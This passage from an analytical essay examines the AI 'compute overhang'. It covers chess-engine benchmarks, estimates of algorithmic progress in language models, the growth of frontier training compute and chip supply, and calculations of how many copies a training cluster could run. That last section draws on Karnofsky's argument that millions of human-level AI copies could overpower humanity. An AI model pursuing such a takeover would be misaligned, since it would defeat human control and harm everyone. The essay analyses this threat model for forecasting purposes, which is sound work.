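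hippke attempted the second match in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. He and Christiano had both favoured Fritz, a leading program of 1997, but versions that old lack the standard interface that automated matches need. He tried another old program, Rebel 6, instead. It lost all 1,000 games against a current Stockfish, which showed that it was weaker but not by how much. He then used two versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older one needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one. Good desktop processors had become only about 8 times faster in those years, and giving the old version that much extra speed closed 189 points of the gap. The whole gap was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which inflate differences. hippke concluded that better algorithms explained 50 to 70% of the improvement. He tested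 only very fast games, of 30 seconds or less, and assumed that the result would hold for longer ones.

So chess contained a large algorithmic overhang, and a 1997 home computer running the software of 2016 could have rivalled IBM's supercomputer. Nobody in 1997 could have written that software quickly, though. Stockfish's developers test each change by playing thousands of fast games, which takes a lot of computing. Some of what chess programs know also comes from large computers working through endgames in advance, and Christiano wanted to exclude that knowledge from the experiment where producing it would have taken too much computing for the time. The experiments show that old hardware could have run a much better program, but not that it was enough to develop one.

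The improvement was also gradual. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes a 2013 review by Grace of several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and that they tended to come in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. Grace thought these figures were optimistic, because people are more likely to notice and measure problems on which progress is fast.

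### Why chess may mislead

A commenter on Christiano's proposal thought the way he chose chess made it a poor guide to AI. Christiano picked it for its long history and consistent measure of performance, but a problem with both is one that no single breakthrough has solved. Chess programs improved through many small tricks that work only for chess. The commenter wrote that on other problems, one paper has cut the compute required by twenty orders of magnitude. If general intelligence is more like those problems, the chess results understate how sudden a software advance can be.

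Neural networks, by contrast, can make an overhang look larger than it was. Another commenter gave the example of KataGo, a Go program that plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core, even when it considers only one line of play per move. Older programs can't reach that level even on a large computing cluster. But KataGo's strength comes from a network that its developers trained on modern hardware with fairly old methods, and nobody could have trained such a network twenty years earlier.

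hippke's own test of a neural chess program, Leela Chess Zero, gave a similar warning. On slow machines it needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000, and some old machines may be unable to run it at all because they have too little memory. He inferred that if AGI depends on some special kind of chip, as neural networks now depend on graphics processors, the existing stock of other computers would be no use to it. The overhang would then be small until factories had made more of the right chips.

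Christiano accepted that improving a neural network is different from improving a chess program, but he still thought that progress in chess programs was informative about progress in neural networks. If doubling the research effort doubles performance in several unrelated fields, that is some evidence that it will do the same in AI. Direct measurements on language models are better evidence, and several have been made since 2024.

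### How much cheaper language models get to train

Researchers measure algorithmic progress in language models by fixing a level of performance and comparing the training compute needed to reach it in different years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did this with hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute required halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of 2.8 each year and 22,000 over the whole period.

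Most tests of language models are useful for only a year or two, after which every new model gets nearly full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty, using 1,324 scores. They then assumed a simple relationship between a model's capability and the compute its developer spent on training it:

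capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the method. To find k, they compared models that a developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes, so that only compute differed. They had enough data for three generations of LLaMA, Meta's family of models, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

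The estimated yearly gain is very sensitive to k. A lower k means that extra compute adds less capability, so better methods must account for more of the observed improvement. The LLaMA 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and a yearly gain of 4 times, while the LLaMA 3.1 models gave a k of 0.12 and a gain of 20 times. Including statistical uncertainty, the gain ranges from 1 to 50 times. Ho and his co-authors were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

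The same month, the LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gave an even higher estimate, for how quickly later developers can reproduce a capability that the leading models have already reached. It grouped models by capability and estimated how fast the training compute in each group fell over time. The median across groups was a factor of 16 a year, according to a summary published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For the next year, the post predicted a factor of 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

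Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, agreed in the discussion that 3 times a year is too low an estimate for catching up. A commenter thought the new estimate too high, because newer models are more likely to have seen the test questions during training or to have been tuned to do well on tests. Many also "reason" at length before answering, which uses more compute at inference, so comparing training compute alone is misleading.

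Estimates of how fast followers catch up are a poor guide to how fast a small group could overtake everyone else. Followers know that the capability is possible, and they can often copy the methods that produced it. A group trying to build the first AGI has neither advantage, so the rates for the most capable models are the relevant ones. Even those may not mainly measure better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain might come from better training data, and that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Agreement between estimates is also weaker support than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates that all show a gain of 3 or 4 times a year and questions what they measure. One is based on training compute, one on the falling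 prices of open models, and one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

These rates give a sense of how large a breakthrough would have to be. Suppose a small team secretly found a method that cut training compute a hundredfold. If ordinary progress is sixfold a year, the team would be about two and a half years ahead of the field. If it is 2.8-fold, the team would be almost four and a half years ahead. Either lead is large, but the twenty-year overhang in the classical argument amounts to a factor of 10,000, and a single method would have to be extraordinary to release all of it.

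### Whether new methods pay off on little hardware

All of these estimates treat a better method as a fixed multiplier, equally useful to a small team and a large company. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They trained small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one improvement at a time, and measured each method's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to reach the same result.

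The researchers expected two methods to work at any scale, and these did help both models. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, and rotary embeddings tell the model the order of words. Each gave the smaller model a gain of about 1.8. Two other methods, which save work when a model processes long texts, made the smaller model worse. One of them, sparse attention, in which each word takes account of only some of the earlier ones, had a gain of 0.5, so it wasted about half the compute. Its gain in the larger model was 0.96, which means that model was almost as efficient with it as without it.

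The results mostly fit the distinction that Sanderson's team drew between compute-dependent and compute-independent methods. However, three of the supposedly independent improvements together gave a 3.5-fold gain in the smaller model and only a 1.8-fold gain in the larger. The larger model was also only just over twice the size of the smaller, and the team stopped training after 50,000 steps, while a full run takes about 600,000. Even so, a small team that tried sparse attention on its own machines would have had good reason to drop it.

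Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated where the 22,000-fold gain since 2012 came from. They replaced components of a small modern language model with older versions and measured how much more compute it then needed. The changes they tested gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold, including the switch to the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other things they couldn't test, the total gain at small scale was about 76-fold, less than a hundredth of 22,000.

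To explain the difference, they trained Transformers and an older type of network, the LSTM, at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text one word after another, while a Transformer processes a whole passage at once. At a modest level of performance the Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient, and at a higher level 29 times. Extending the two curves gives a gain of about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and 352 times at those of 2023. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data adds a factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at all scales add 2.6:

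352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Their more exact figure is 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain comes from the Transformer and the new rule, the two changes that help more as compute increases.

The study's weak point is its extrapolation. The largest Transformer it trained had 29 million parameters, but the 2023 figure applies to runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, far larger than any in the experiment. That figure depends heavily on the slope of the LSTM's curve. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well but never made the same effort for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

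If this result is roughly right, a small team is less likely to surprise the world with a sudden advance. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer limited to 10^16 FLOP might have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of better algorithms, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have delivered through better chips. The gains in the thousands went to developers who could afford the largest runs. They add that a method may look unremarkable, or even harmful, until somebody tries it at scale, so a shortage of compute can prevent people from noticing a breakthrough as well as from using it.

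*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes this to an extreme in an appendix. The usual model multiplies the quality of algorithms by training compute to get capability. In the appendix's model, better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough compute to use them. If AI researchers greatly improved algorithms overnight, most of the improvement would have no effect until someone built more computers. The appendix presents this model as a limiting case, and the experiments suggest that the truth lies between the two models.

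### Whether researchers can find new methods on little hardware

A method that needs a great deal of compute to be useful can take very little to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the original researchers used to develop them. About half could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. A separate limit of eight H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, would also have allowed about half. A quarter took almost no computation to develop because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently, although some needed many chips for a short test.

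The Transformer is on his list. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for all the experiments in their paper, on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 running at full speed could do that much calculation in about eleven hours.

Barnett counted only published experiments. He left out failed attempts, the earlier work that each innovation built on, and the larger tests that later showed it was worth using. He also had no access to the methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google keep secret. Discovery therefore takes more compute than his figures show. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly, and under a strict limit they would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

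Together with the work on scale, his findings separate two versions of the classical argument. In the first, a few people in a basement find the missing insight and overtake everybody. They might well find it, but they would get only a small part of its value from their own machines. In the second, somebody who already has an enormous cluster gets the insight. Gundlach estimates that the Transformer gave a gain of about 77 times in 2017, which rose to 352 times over the next six years only as developers built larger clusters. Had those clusters existed in 2017, the larger gain would have been available as soon as someone tried the method on them. Scale-dependent methods therefore make a sudden jump less likely for a small team and more likely for a large company with spare chips.

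Discoveries made with little hardware may also be getting rarer. Barnett found that, for innovations that needed significant compute, the amount researchers used grew about 2.5-fold a year, faster than chips got cheaper. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take around 10^24 FLOP and a cluster of about 1,000 H100s. A well-funded start-up could rent that much, but it would be only a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used for the largest models of 2025.

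## The record of how frontier training took up the hardware

The classical writers expected hardware to pile up unused while researchers searched for the right software. Since 2012, developers have instead bought AI chips about as fast as factories could make them. But any one training run uses only a small part of the chips they have bought.

### Why developers spend what they have

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton described seventy years of AI research in which overhangs formed repeatedly. Researchers usually worked as if their computing power would stay the same, in which case the main way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation became available, and general methods that could use it overtook the hand-built ones. Deep search beat Kasparov at chess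 in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did much more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

Sutton argues that search and learning are the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows. Extra hardware does little for a field that relies on other methods, as the classical argument assumes, but once the field adopts learning, every additional chip helps at least a little.

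How much it is worth became clearer in January 2020, when a team at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models. The team measured a model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next word of a text, and found that it fell smoothly as training compute rose:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Each further 11% reduction takes another tenfold increase in compute. Because these returns are predictable, a developer can train a few small models, extend the trend line, and estimate what a run a hundred times larger would achieve before paying for it. The developer then has reason to keep enlarging the run until the next increase would cost more than it would bring in. Grace had guessed that developers would buy hardware in this way, and the scaling laws gave them a way to decide how much to buy.

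### Gaming cards, 2012 to 2017

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a leading image-recognition contest. Its makers had trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming graphics cards. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as *AI and Compute*, estimates that the training took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, assuming the program ran at a third of the cards' rated speed.

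For the half-century before that, the compute in the best-known AI results had doubled about every two years, roughly in step with Moore's law, so researchers were spending about the same amount on hardware per experiment. In a comment on *Are we in an AI overhang?*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern credited Moravec with foreseeing this. Moravec had assumed that nobody would give AI researchers a supercomputer until AI had proved itself, so the field would have to wait until a graduate student could buy enough computing power for about $1,000.

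At the start of 2012 there was a large scale-up overhang, because machines far bigger than AlexNet's two gaming cards existed and nobody was using them to train neural networks. Developers spent the next five years catching up. By late 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that taught itself Go, had used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. The doubling time had fallen from two years to 3.4 months, so compute was growing more than tenfold each year. Moore's law would have given a factor of about six over the same period. The remaining factor of 50,000 came from longer training, specialised chips and, above all, using more chips at once. AlexNet's cards cost around a thousand dollars, and by 2018 the hardware for the largest runs cost several million.

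Money alone could not have closed the gap in a year, because nobody knew how to make a thousand chips work on one network. OpenAI found that most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips. From 2014 to 2016, the large ones used 10 to 100, and adding more brought diminishing returns. Better ways to divide the work and faster connections between chips came only in 2016 and 2017. The 2012 overhang therefore shrank only as fast as engineering improved, by about a factor of ten a year.

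OpenAI's analysts also noted that spare capacity remained. Most neural-network computing in 2018 was for inference, and companies could switch those chips to training. They could also buy many more, as the world was spending $1 trillion a year on hardware. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, replied that growth at this rate would soon be unaffordable, because a $5 million cluster that grew tenfold a year would cost billions within three or four years, even allowing for cheaper chips.

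### GPT-3 and the overhang of 2020

Growth in the largest training runs nearly stopped after AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute. *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the 3.4-month doubling as continuing more or less without a break from AlexNet to GPT-3. If the 1.5-fold figure is right, that description is wrong, because two and a half years at the old rate would have produced a run about 500 times larger than AlphaGo Zero. The doubling time averaged about five months from 2012 to 2020, but nearly all the growth came before 2018.

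GPT-3 was still a leap for language models, with over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Gwern observed that it could follow instructions and pick up a new task from a few examples, which GPT-2 could not. It was expensive for a deep learning project but cheap compared with projects in science, business or the military. In a post written weeks after GPT-3 appeared, Jones predicted that it would prompt companies such as Google and Facebook to start projects a hundred times larger within months.

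He went through what might prevent this and thought most of the obstacles could be overcome:

- On his reading of the published work, scaling might break down at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than three times GPT-3's compute. He suspected that he had misunderstood something.
- A model trained with 1,000 times the compute would want about 10 trillion words or word fragments of text. He thought there was enough in the world.
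- Developers would have to connect 500,000 chips instead of 500. He considered this a possibly serious problem, and one that might take longer than a few months to solve.
- If many companies trained similar models, competition would drive down the profits. He thought there was so much human work to replace that this would not deter them.

Someone asked why Google, whose researchers had invented the Transformer, had not already trained such a model in secret. Gwern answered that its managers did not believe in scale. In his account, Google had two AI laboratories: Google Brain, which concentrated on products, and DeepMind, which expected to build intelligence piece by piece, using the brain as a guide. OpenAI had less money than either and had bet the company on making simple networks bigger. Its rivals could have copied it cheaply, he wrote, but they lacked "the courage of their convictions".

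Nine months later, no public project had come close to a hundred times GPT-3's compute. Jones admitted that events had fallen well short of his fears and that he had underestimated how hard it would be to persuade people with large budgets. He still thought the overhang existed, and he was right. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, some 65 times as much as GPT-3. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 1,500 times as much as GPT-3. Jones had estimated that technology companies could already support a scale-up of 100 to 1,000 times "in the very-near-term". Developers took nearly three years after GPT-3 to approach the low end of that range and about five to pass the high end.

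| Training run | Year | Compute (FLOP) | Growth per year since the run above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | – |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 2 × 10^23 | 12-fold |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 1.2-fold |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 4.5-fold |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 4-fold |

In 2012 and again in 2020, developers could have used vastly more hardware than they did, and a striking result showed that it was worth using. Training compute then grew by a factor of 4 to 12 a year, much faster than Moore's law but far slower than in the classical scenario, where the available hardware is taken up within days or weeks. It is hard to say how much of the delay after 2020 was due to disbelief and how much to engineering. If disbelief was the larger part, developers might use up the next overhang faster, since executives no longer need persuading.

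### Fivefold a year, with a detour

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The cost of training rose about 3.5-fold a year. The performance of AI chips per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023, and 3.5 × 1.5 is a little over five. So on a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the growth in compute came from higher spending and a quarter from better chips. If developers' budgets stopped growing, training runs would still grow, but only by about 50% a year.

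The most capable models have not always been the largest. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI argues that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5, its August 2025 flagship, than GPT-4.5, the model before it. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict huge amounts of text, then post-train it to do particular tasks well. Until 2024, pre-training typically took a hundred times as much compute as post-training. Then researchers found ways to use post-training to make models reason at length before they answer. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million and $2 million.

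OpenAI could in principle have applied the new method to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have needed more experiments and post-training data than it had time for while Anthropic's models were beating its own at programming. It scaled up post-training on a smaller model instead. Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, although the very largest runs kept growing at the old rate. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, adds that extra scale had not clearly helped xAI, whose Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models. One explanation is that xAI lacked its rivals' better methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said that a developer wants to be sure of its algorithm before committing to a very large run.

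Meanwhile, companies kept building data centres. Training runs were growing more slowly than the clusters that could hold them, and Epoch AI warned that compute scaling "could come back with a vengeance". A scale-up overhang was forming in the middle of the deep-learning boom, not because of any rule but because developers had temporarily found a better use for their chips.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, may not have used up that slack. OpenAI said it had trained the model on more than 100,000 graphics chips at its Stargate site in Texas. Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến*, a Vietnamese news report, took a post by Nvidia's chief executive to mean 100,000 complete systems. The figure must refer to single chips, because each system holds 72 chips and 100,000 systems would have more computing power than all the AI chips operating in the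 world at the end of 2025.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute that run took, but public figures allow a rough estimate. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* counts 550,000 chips of the Grace Blackwell generation in Colossus 2, xAI's largest cluster. Epoch AI puts that cluster at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, meaning it is as fast as 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each of the newer chips therefore equals about 2.7 H100s, and 100,000 of them equal about 270,000. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives unofficial figures of 90 to 120 days for the training and $500 million to $1 billion for its cost. If the chips ran at a third of their rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s per H100, the run took 7 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

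That is less than twice Grok 4's total, fourteen months later. At fivefold growth a year, it would have been more than six times as large. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and OpenAI may have used well over 100,000 chips. Still, other evidence suggests that the largest runs have fallen behind the trend. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg used Epoch AI's database to chart the cost of the most expensive run to date, and found that it had risen about tenfold from GPT-4 to July 2026. At 3.5-fold growth a year, it would have risen about sixtyfold. Some of this shortfall may just be missing data, because developers publish so little about their recent models.

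### How few of the world's chips one run needs

By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If installation took three months, about 16 million were running. The stock had tripled during the year, and at that rate about 28 million would have been running by mid-2026. Astra's 270,000 would have been about 1% of that total.

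Two years earlier, the biggest runs used a similar share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five months in 2024. The world had perhaps 3 to 4 million at the time, so the run used between 1% and 3% of them. Over those two years, the biggest runs therefore grew about as fast as the total supply of chips, and 97% or more of the supply was always used for other things.

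Much of the rest belongs to companies that don't train frontier models. Estimates for the five developers with the most compute in December 2025, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), add up to less than 40% of the world's running chips:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
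| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The other chips run smaller developers' models, copies of open models, and systems for images, biology or advertising. Google rents out about half of its AI computing power to cloud customers. Meta used about half of its chips in mid-2025 to choose the posts and advertisements its users see.

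The final training run is a minor expense even for a frontier developer. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that only 9.6% of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. That is about 7% of the company's total compute spending. Inference took 26%, and experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models took the other two-thirds. In 2025 spending on research and inference was roughly equal.

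Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish similar figures when they sold shares in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's research spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's. Denain and Wu found that only MiniMax's figure fits the expectation that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked for the leaders, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The figures also measure spending rather than FLOP. Final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

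### What limits the next scale-up

These fleets could soon support training runs several times larger than Grok 4's. If xAI devoted all of Colossus 2 to a single run for 100 days, at a third of rated speed, the run would use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight to nine times the compute used to train Grok 4. OpenAI could reach about five times Grok 4's compute with half the compute it had at the end of 2025, though it would have to link chips at different sites. By Stein-Perlman's measure of a scale-up overhang, the gap is therefore a little less than one order of magnitude. A gap of two orders of magnitude would require more than 17 million H100s for 100 days, more than the combined capacity of all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025.

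In 2020 Jones estimated that existing budgets could cover training runs two or three orders of magnitude larger. Developers have since used most of that room. Using the rest requires a larger sacrifice, because the chips are already earning money or testing ideas. A developer that diverted them to one huge run would lose revenue and the experiments it needs to judge whether the run was worth doing.

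Adding more chips takes time. Epoch AI says it takes about two years to build a data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Huang said that 400,000 Nvidia chips would soon come into service, and Infobae estimates that a cluster of that size would need about 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling. Huang gave no date for a training run, and TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* pointed out that he has a financial interest in selling chips. Each AI chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. A memory shortage can delay chips that are otherwise finished.

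Money is becoming a limit too. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's success, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. The big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Total spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year by 2026, nearly 1% of world output. OpenAI's computing power rose 17-fold in two years, faster than the total, so its share grew. Epoch AI calculates that if the two leading developers, with 20% of the world's compute between them, keep growing a third faster than the total, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that they could grow only as fast as the supply, and a fourfold increase each year would require world spending to more than double annually. The author thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds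 up economic growth.

Rental prices are the most direct test of whether AI chips are idle, because if many were unused, their owners would cut prices to find customers. The hourly rate rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, even though the chips were getting older.

### Which premise fails

From 2012 onwards, more compute made neural networks better at every scale anyone tried, so companies bought chips years before they had anything like AGI. Grace and Christiano had predicted this. The classical premise that hardware stays almost useless until researchers find the missing idea was therefore wrong for deep learning, and a large stock of AI chips is unlikely to be sitting unused when someone finishes the software for AGI.

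The opposite case, in which hardware is the limit, has not held up well either. Shulman and Sandberg supposed that the first human-level AI would then take nearly all the computing power its makers could afford, leaving little room to expand. But frontier developers train their best models with a small fraction of their chips, and a model worth more than their experiments, products and advertising systems could take over the rest. In the example that opened the classical argument, the million suitable computers were also busy with other work, and their owners switched because the new program was more valuable. With high chip prices, such a switch would have a cost, but it is still possible. The number of copies that could then run depends on the ratio of training to inference compute, which has grown along with the training runs.

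The record also covers only one family of methods. For fifty years before 2012, AI researchers used about as much hardware as a small laboratory could afford, while much larger machines were used for other work. Sutton's history describes several such periods, each of which ended when somebody adopted a method that could use the larger machines. If AGI needs an idea that today's networks lack, the time since 2012 is poor evidence about how much hardware will be available for it. The stock of hardware would be far larger than in 2012, since 20 million H100s can do about as much arithmetic in one second as AlexNet's two cards could do in two centuries at full speed.

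Such a switch can also happen quickly between companies. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its competitor xAI, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI seems to have used for Astra. Renting let Anthropic add this capacity without waiting for a new data centre or chip factory.

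## Calculations of how many copies a training cluster could run

Because the chips that trained a model can run a great many copies of it, a run-copies overhang can exist even while companies buy chips as fast as factories make them. A simple division gives the number of copies:

copies running at once = training compute / (length of the run in seconds × FLOP/s for one copy)

### Karnofsky's estimate and the 2024 post

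In his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity because there would be so many of them. He took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses comparisons with the brain and evolution to estimate how much compute human-level AI will need. Karnofsky assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 FLOP to train, and run at 10^14 FLOP/s. The compute used to train it could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population.

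10^14 is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate of the compute needed to run the system, and 10^30 is ten times her central estimate of the compute available in 2036. Karnofsky chose these values to represent an early arrival, and noted that her central estimates would give even more copies, but at a later date. He also expected the number to grow after the first day, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could look for ways to run on less of it.

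*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, which the LessWrong user devrandom posted in April 2024, bases its estimate on the cluster of about 24,000 H100 chips that Meta used to train its Llama 3 models. One H100 could produce about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second from the 70-billion-parameter version. If a copy needs 40 tokens a second, each chip can run 50 copies and the whole cluster can run 1.2 million. Karnofsky's total is far higher, mainly because the training run he imagined is 2,000 times the size of Grok 4's.

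The post assumes that an AGI would have the same ratio of training compute to running compute as Llama 3. That ratio depends mostly on how much data the model is trained on. By the usual estimate, training on a token takes about three times as much calculation as producing one, because training also works backwards through the network to adjust the parameters. The compute that trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens could therefore produce about 45 trillion, whatever the model's size. That is enough for 140,000 copies to work for a year at 10 tokens a second. An AGI that learned from far less data would leave a much smaller overhang. devrandom thought this unlikely, because by the post's estimate a child takes in about 6 × 10^15 bits while growing up, mostly through vision, which is about 25 times as much data as Llama 3's training text contained.

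### The sum for a recent training run

Grok 4's training compute was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the run lasted 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the chips did about 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP every second. Suppose that producing one token takes 4 × 10^11 FLOP, which is about what a model needs if it uses 200 billion parameters for each token. Suppose also that a copy works at 10 tokens a second, close to a commenter's estimate that people think at about 9. Each copy then uses 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and the cluster can run

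5.8 × 10^19 / (4 × 10^12) ≈ 14 million copies

This is the ideal case, in which the chips do useful arithmetic at the same rate as during training. The 2024 post's figure of 2,000 tokens a second implies that they nearly can, at least for short texts, because it puts an H100 at about 28% of its rated speed. If the chips reach only a tenth of the training rate, the cluster can run 1.4 million copies.

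A mistake of a given factor in any of these numbers changes the answer by the same factor, so the assumption that matters most is the one that could be furthest from the truth. The training compute is probably right to within a factor of two or three, and the efficiency to within a factor of ten or so. The compute that a human-level copy needs is uncertain by a factor of more than a hundred:

| Assumption about one copy | FLOP/s per copy | Copies, ideal case | Copies at a tenth of the efficiency |
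|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^11 FLOP a token, 10 tokens a second | 4 × 10^12 | 14 million | 1.4 million |
| The same model at 40 tokens a second | 1.6 × 10^13 | 3.6 million | 360,000 |
| Karnofsky's figure | 10^14 | 580,000 | 58,000 |
| Cotra's central estimate | 10^15 | 58,000 | 5,800 |

The smallest number in the table is about the number of people a frontier developer employs, and copies can work around the clock. But the first two rows assume that a model producing tokens at the speed of human thought gets as much done as a person, and nobody has shown this for any model. If the work takes ten times as many tokens, the copies do the work of a tenth as many people.

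### Memory, longer tasks and customers

Commenters on the 2024 post objected that memory would limit the number of copies, since each copy has to keep a record of what it has read and written. Copies running on the same chips can share the model's parameters, but each needs its own record. Grok 4's training run would have taken about 175,000 H100s at a third of their rated speed, and each H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the whole cluster has about 14 million gigabytes. Fourteen million copies would get one gigabyte each, with no room left for the model. If a copy needs 100 gigabytes, the limit is 140,000 copies, however fast the chips are. One commenter thought that AGI might need a model the size of the brain, with about 100 trillion parameters. Even if each copy's record needed only 1% as much memory as the parameters, a million copies would need around 10 million chips.

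Another commenter replied that prices suggested a smaller penalty. OpenAI charged three times as much for each token a model wrote as for each it read, and Anthropic five times as much. The commenter put the real difference in efficiency at 3 to 10 times. Models read text about as efficiently as they train on it, so a tenth of the ideal number of copies is at the pessimistic end of this range. The first commenter answered that these prices average over many short requests, and that the penalty grows with the length of the record, which would have to cover days of work for an AI doing an engineer's job.

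The same commenter worked out what this cost in 2024. At 9 tokens a second, a person thinks about 260,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the leading models for programming, could take in 128,000 at once. An input that filled this limit cost about $1.25, and a 1,000-token reply cost about $0.03. An agent, a model that works through a long task step by step, may reread its whole record at every step, so its total cost grows with the square of the time it works. Developers have since reduced this cost by storing what the model has already processed, but this takes up memory.

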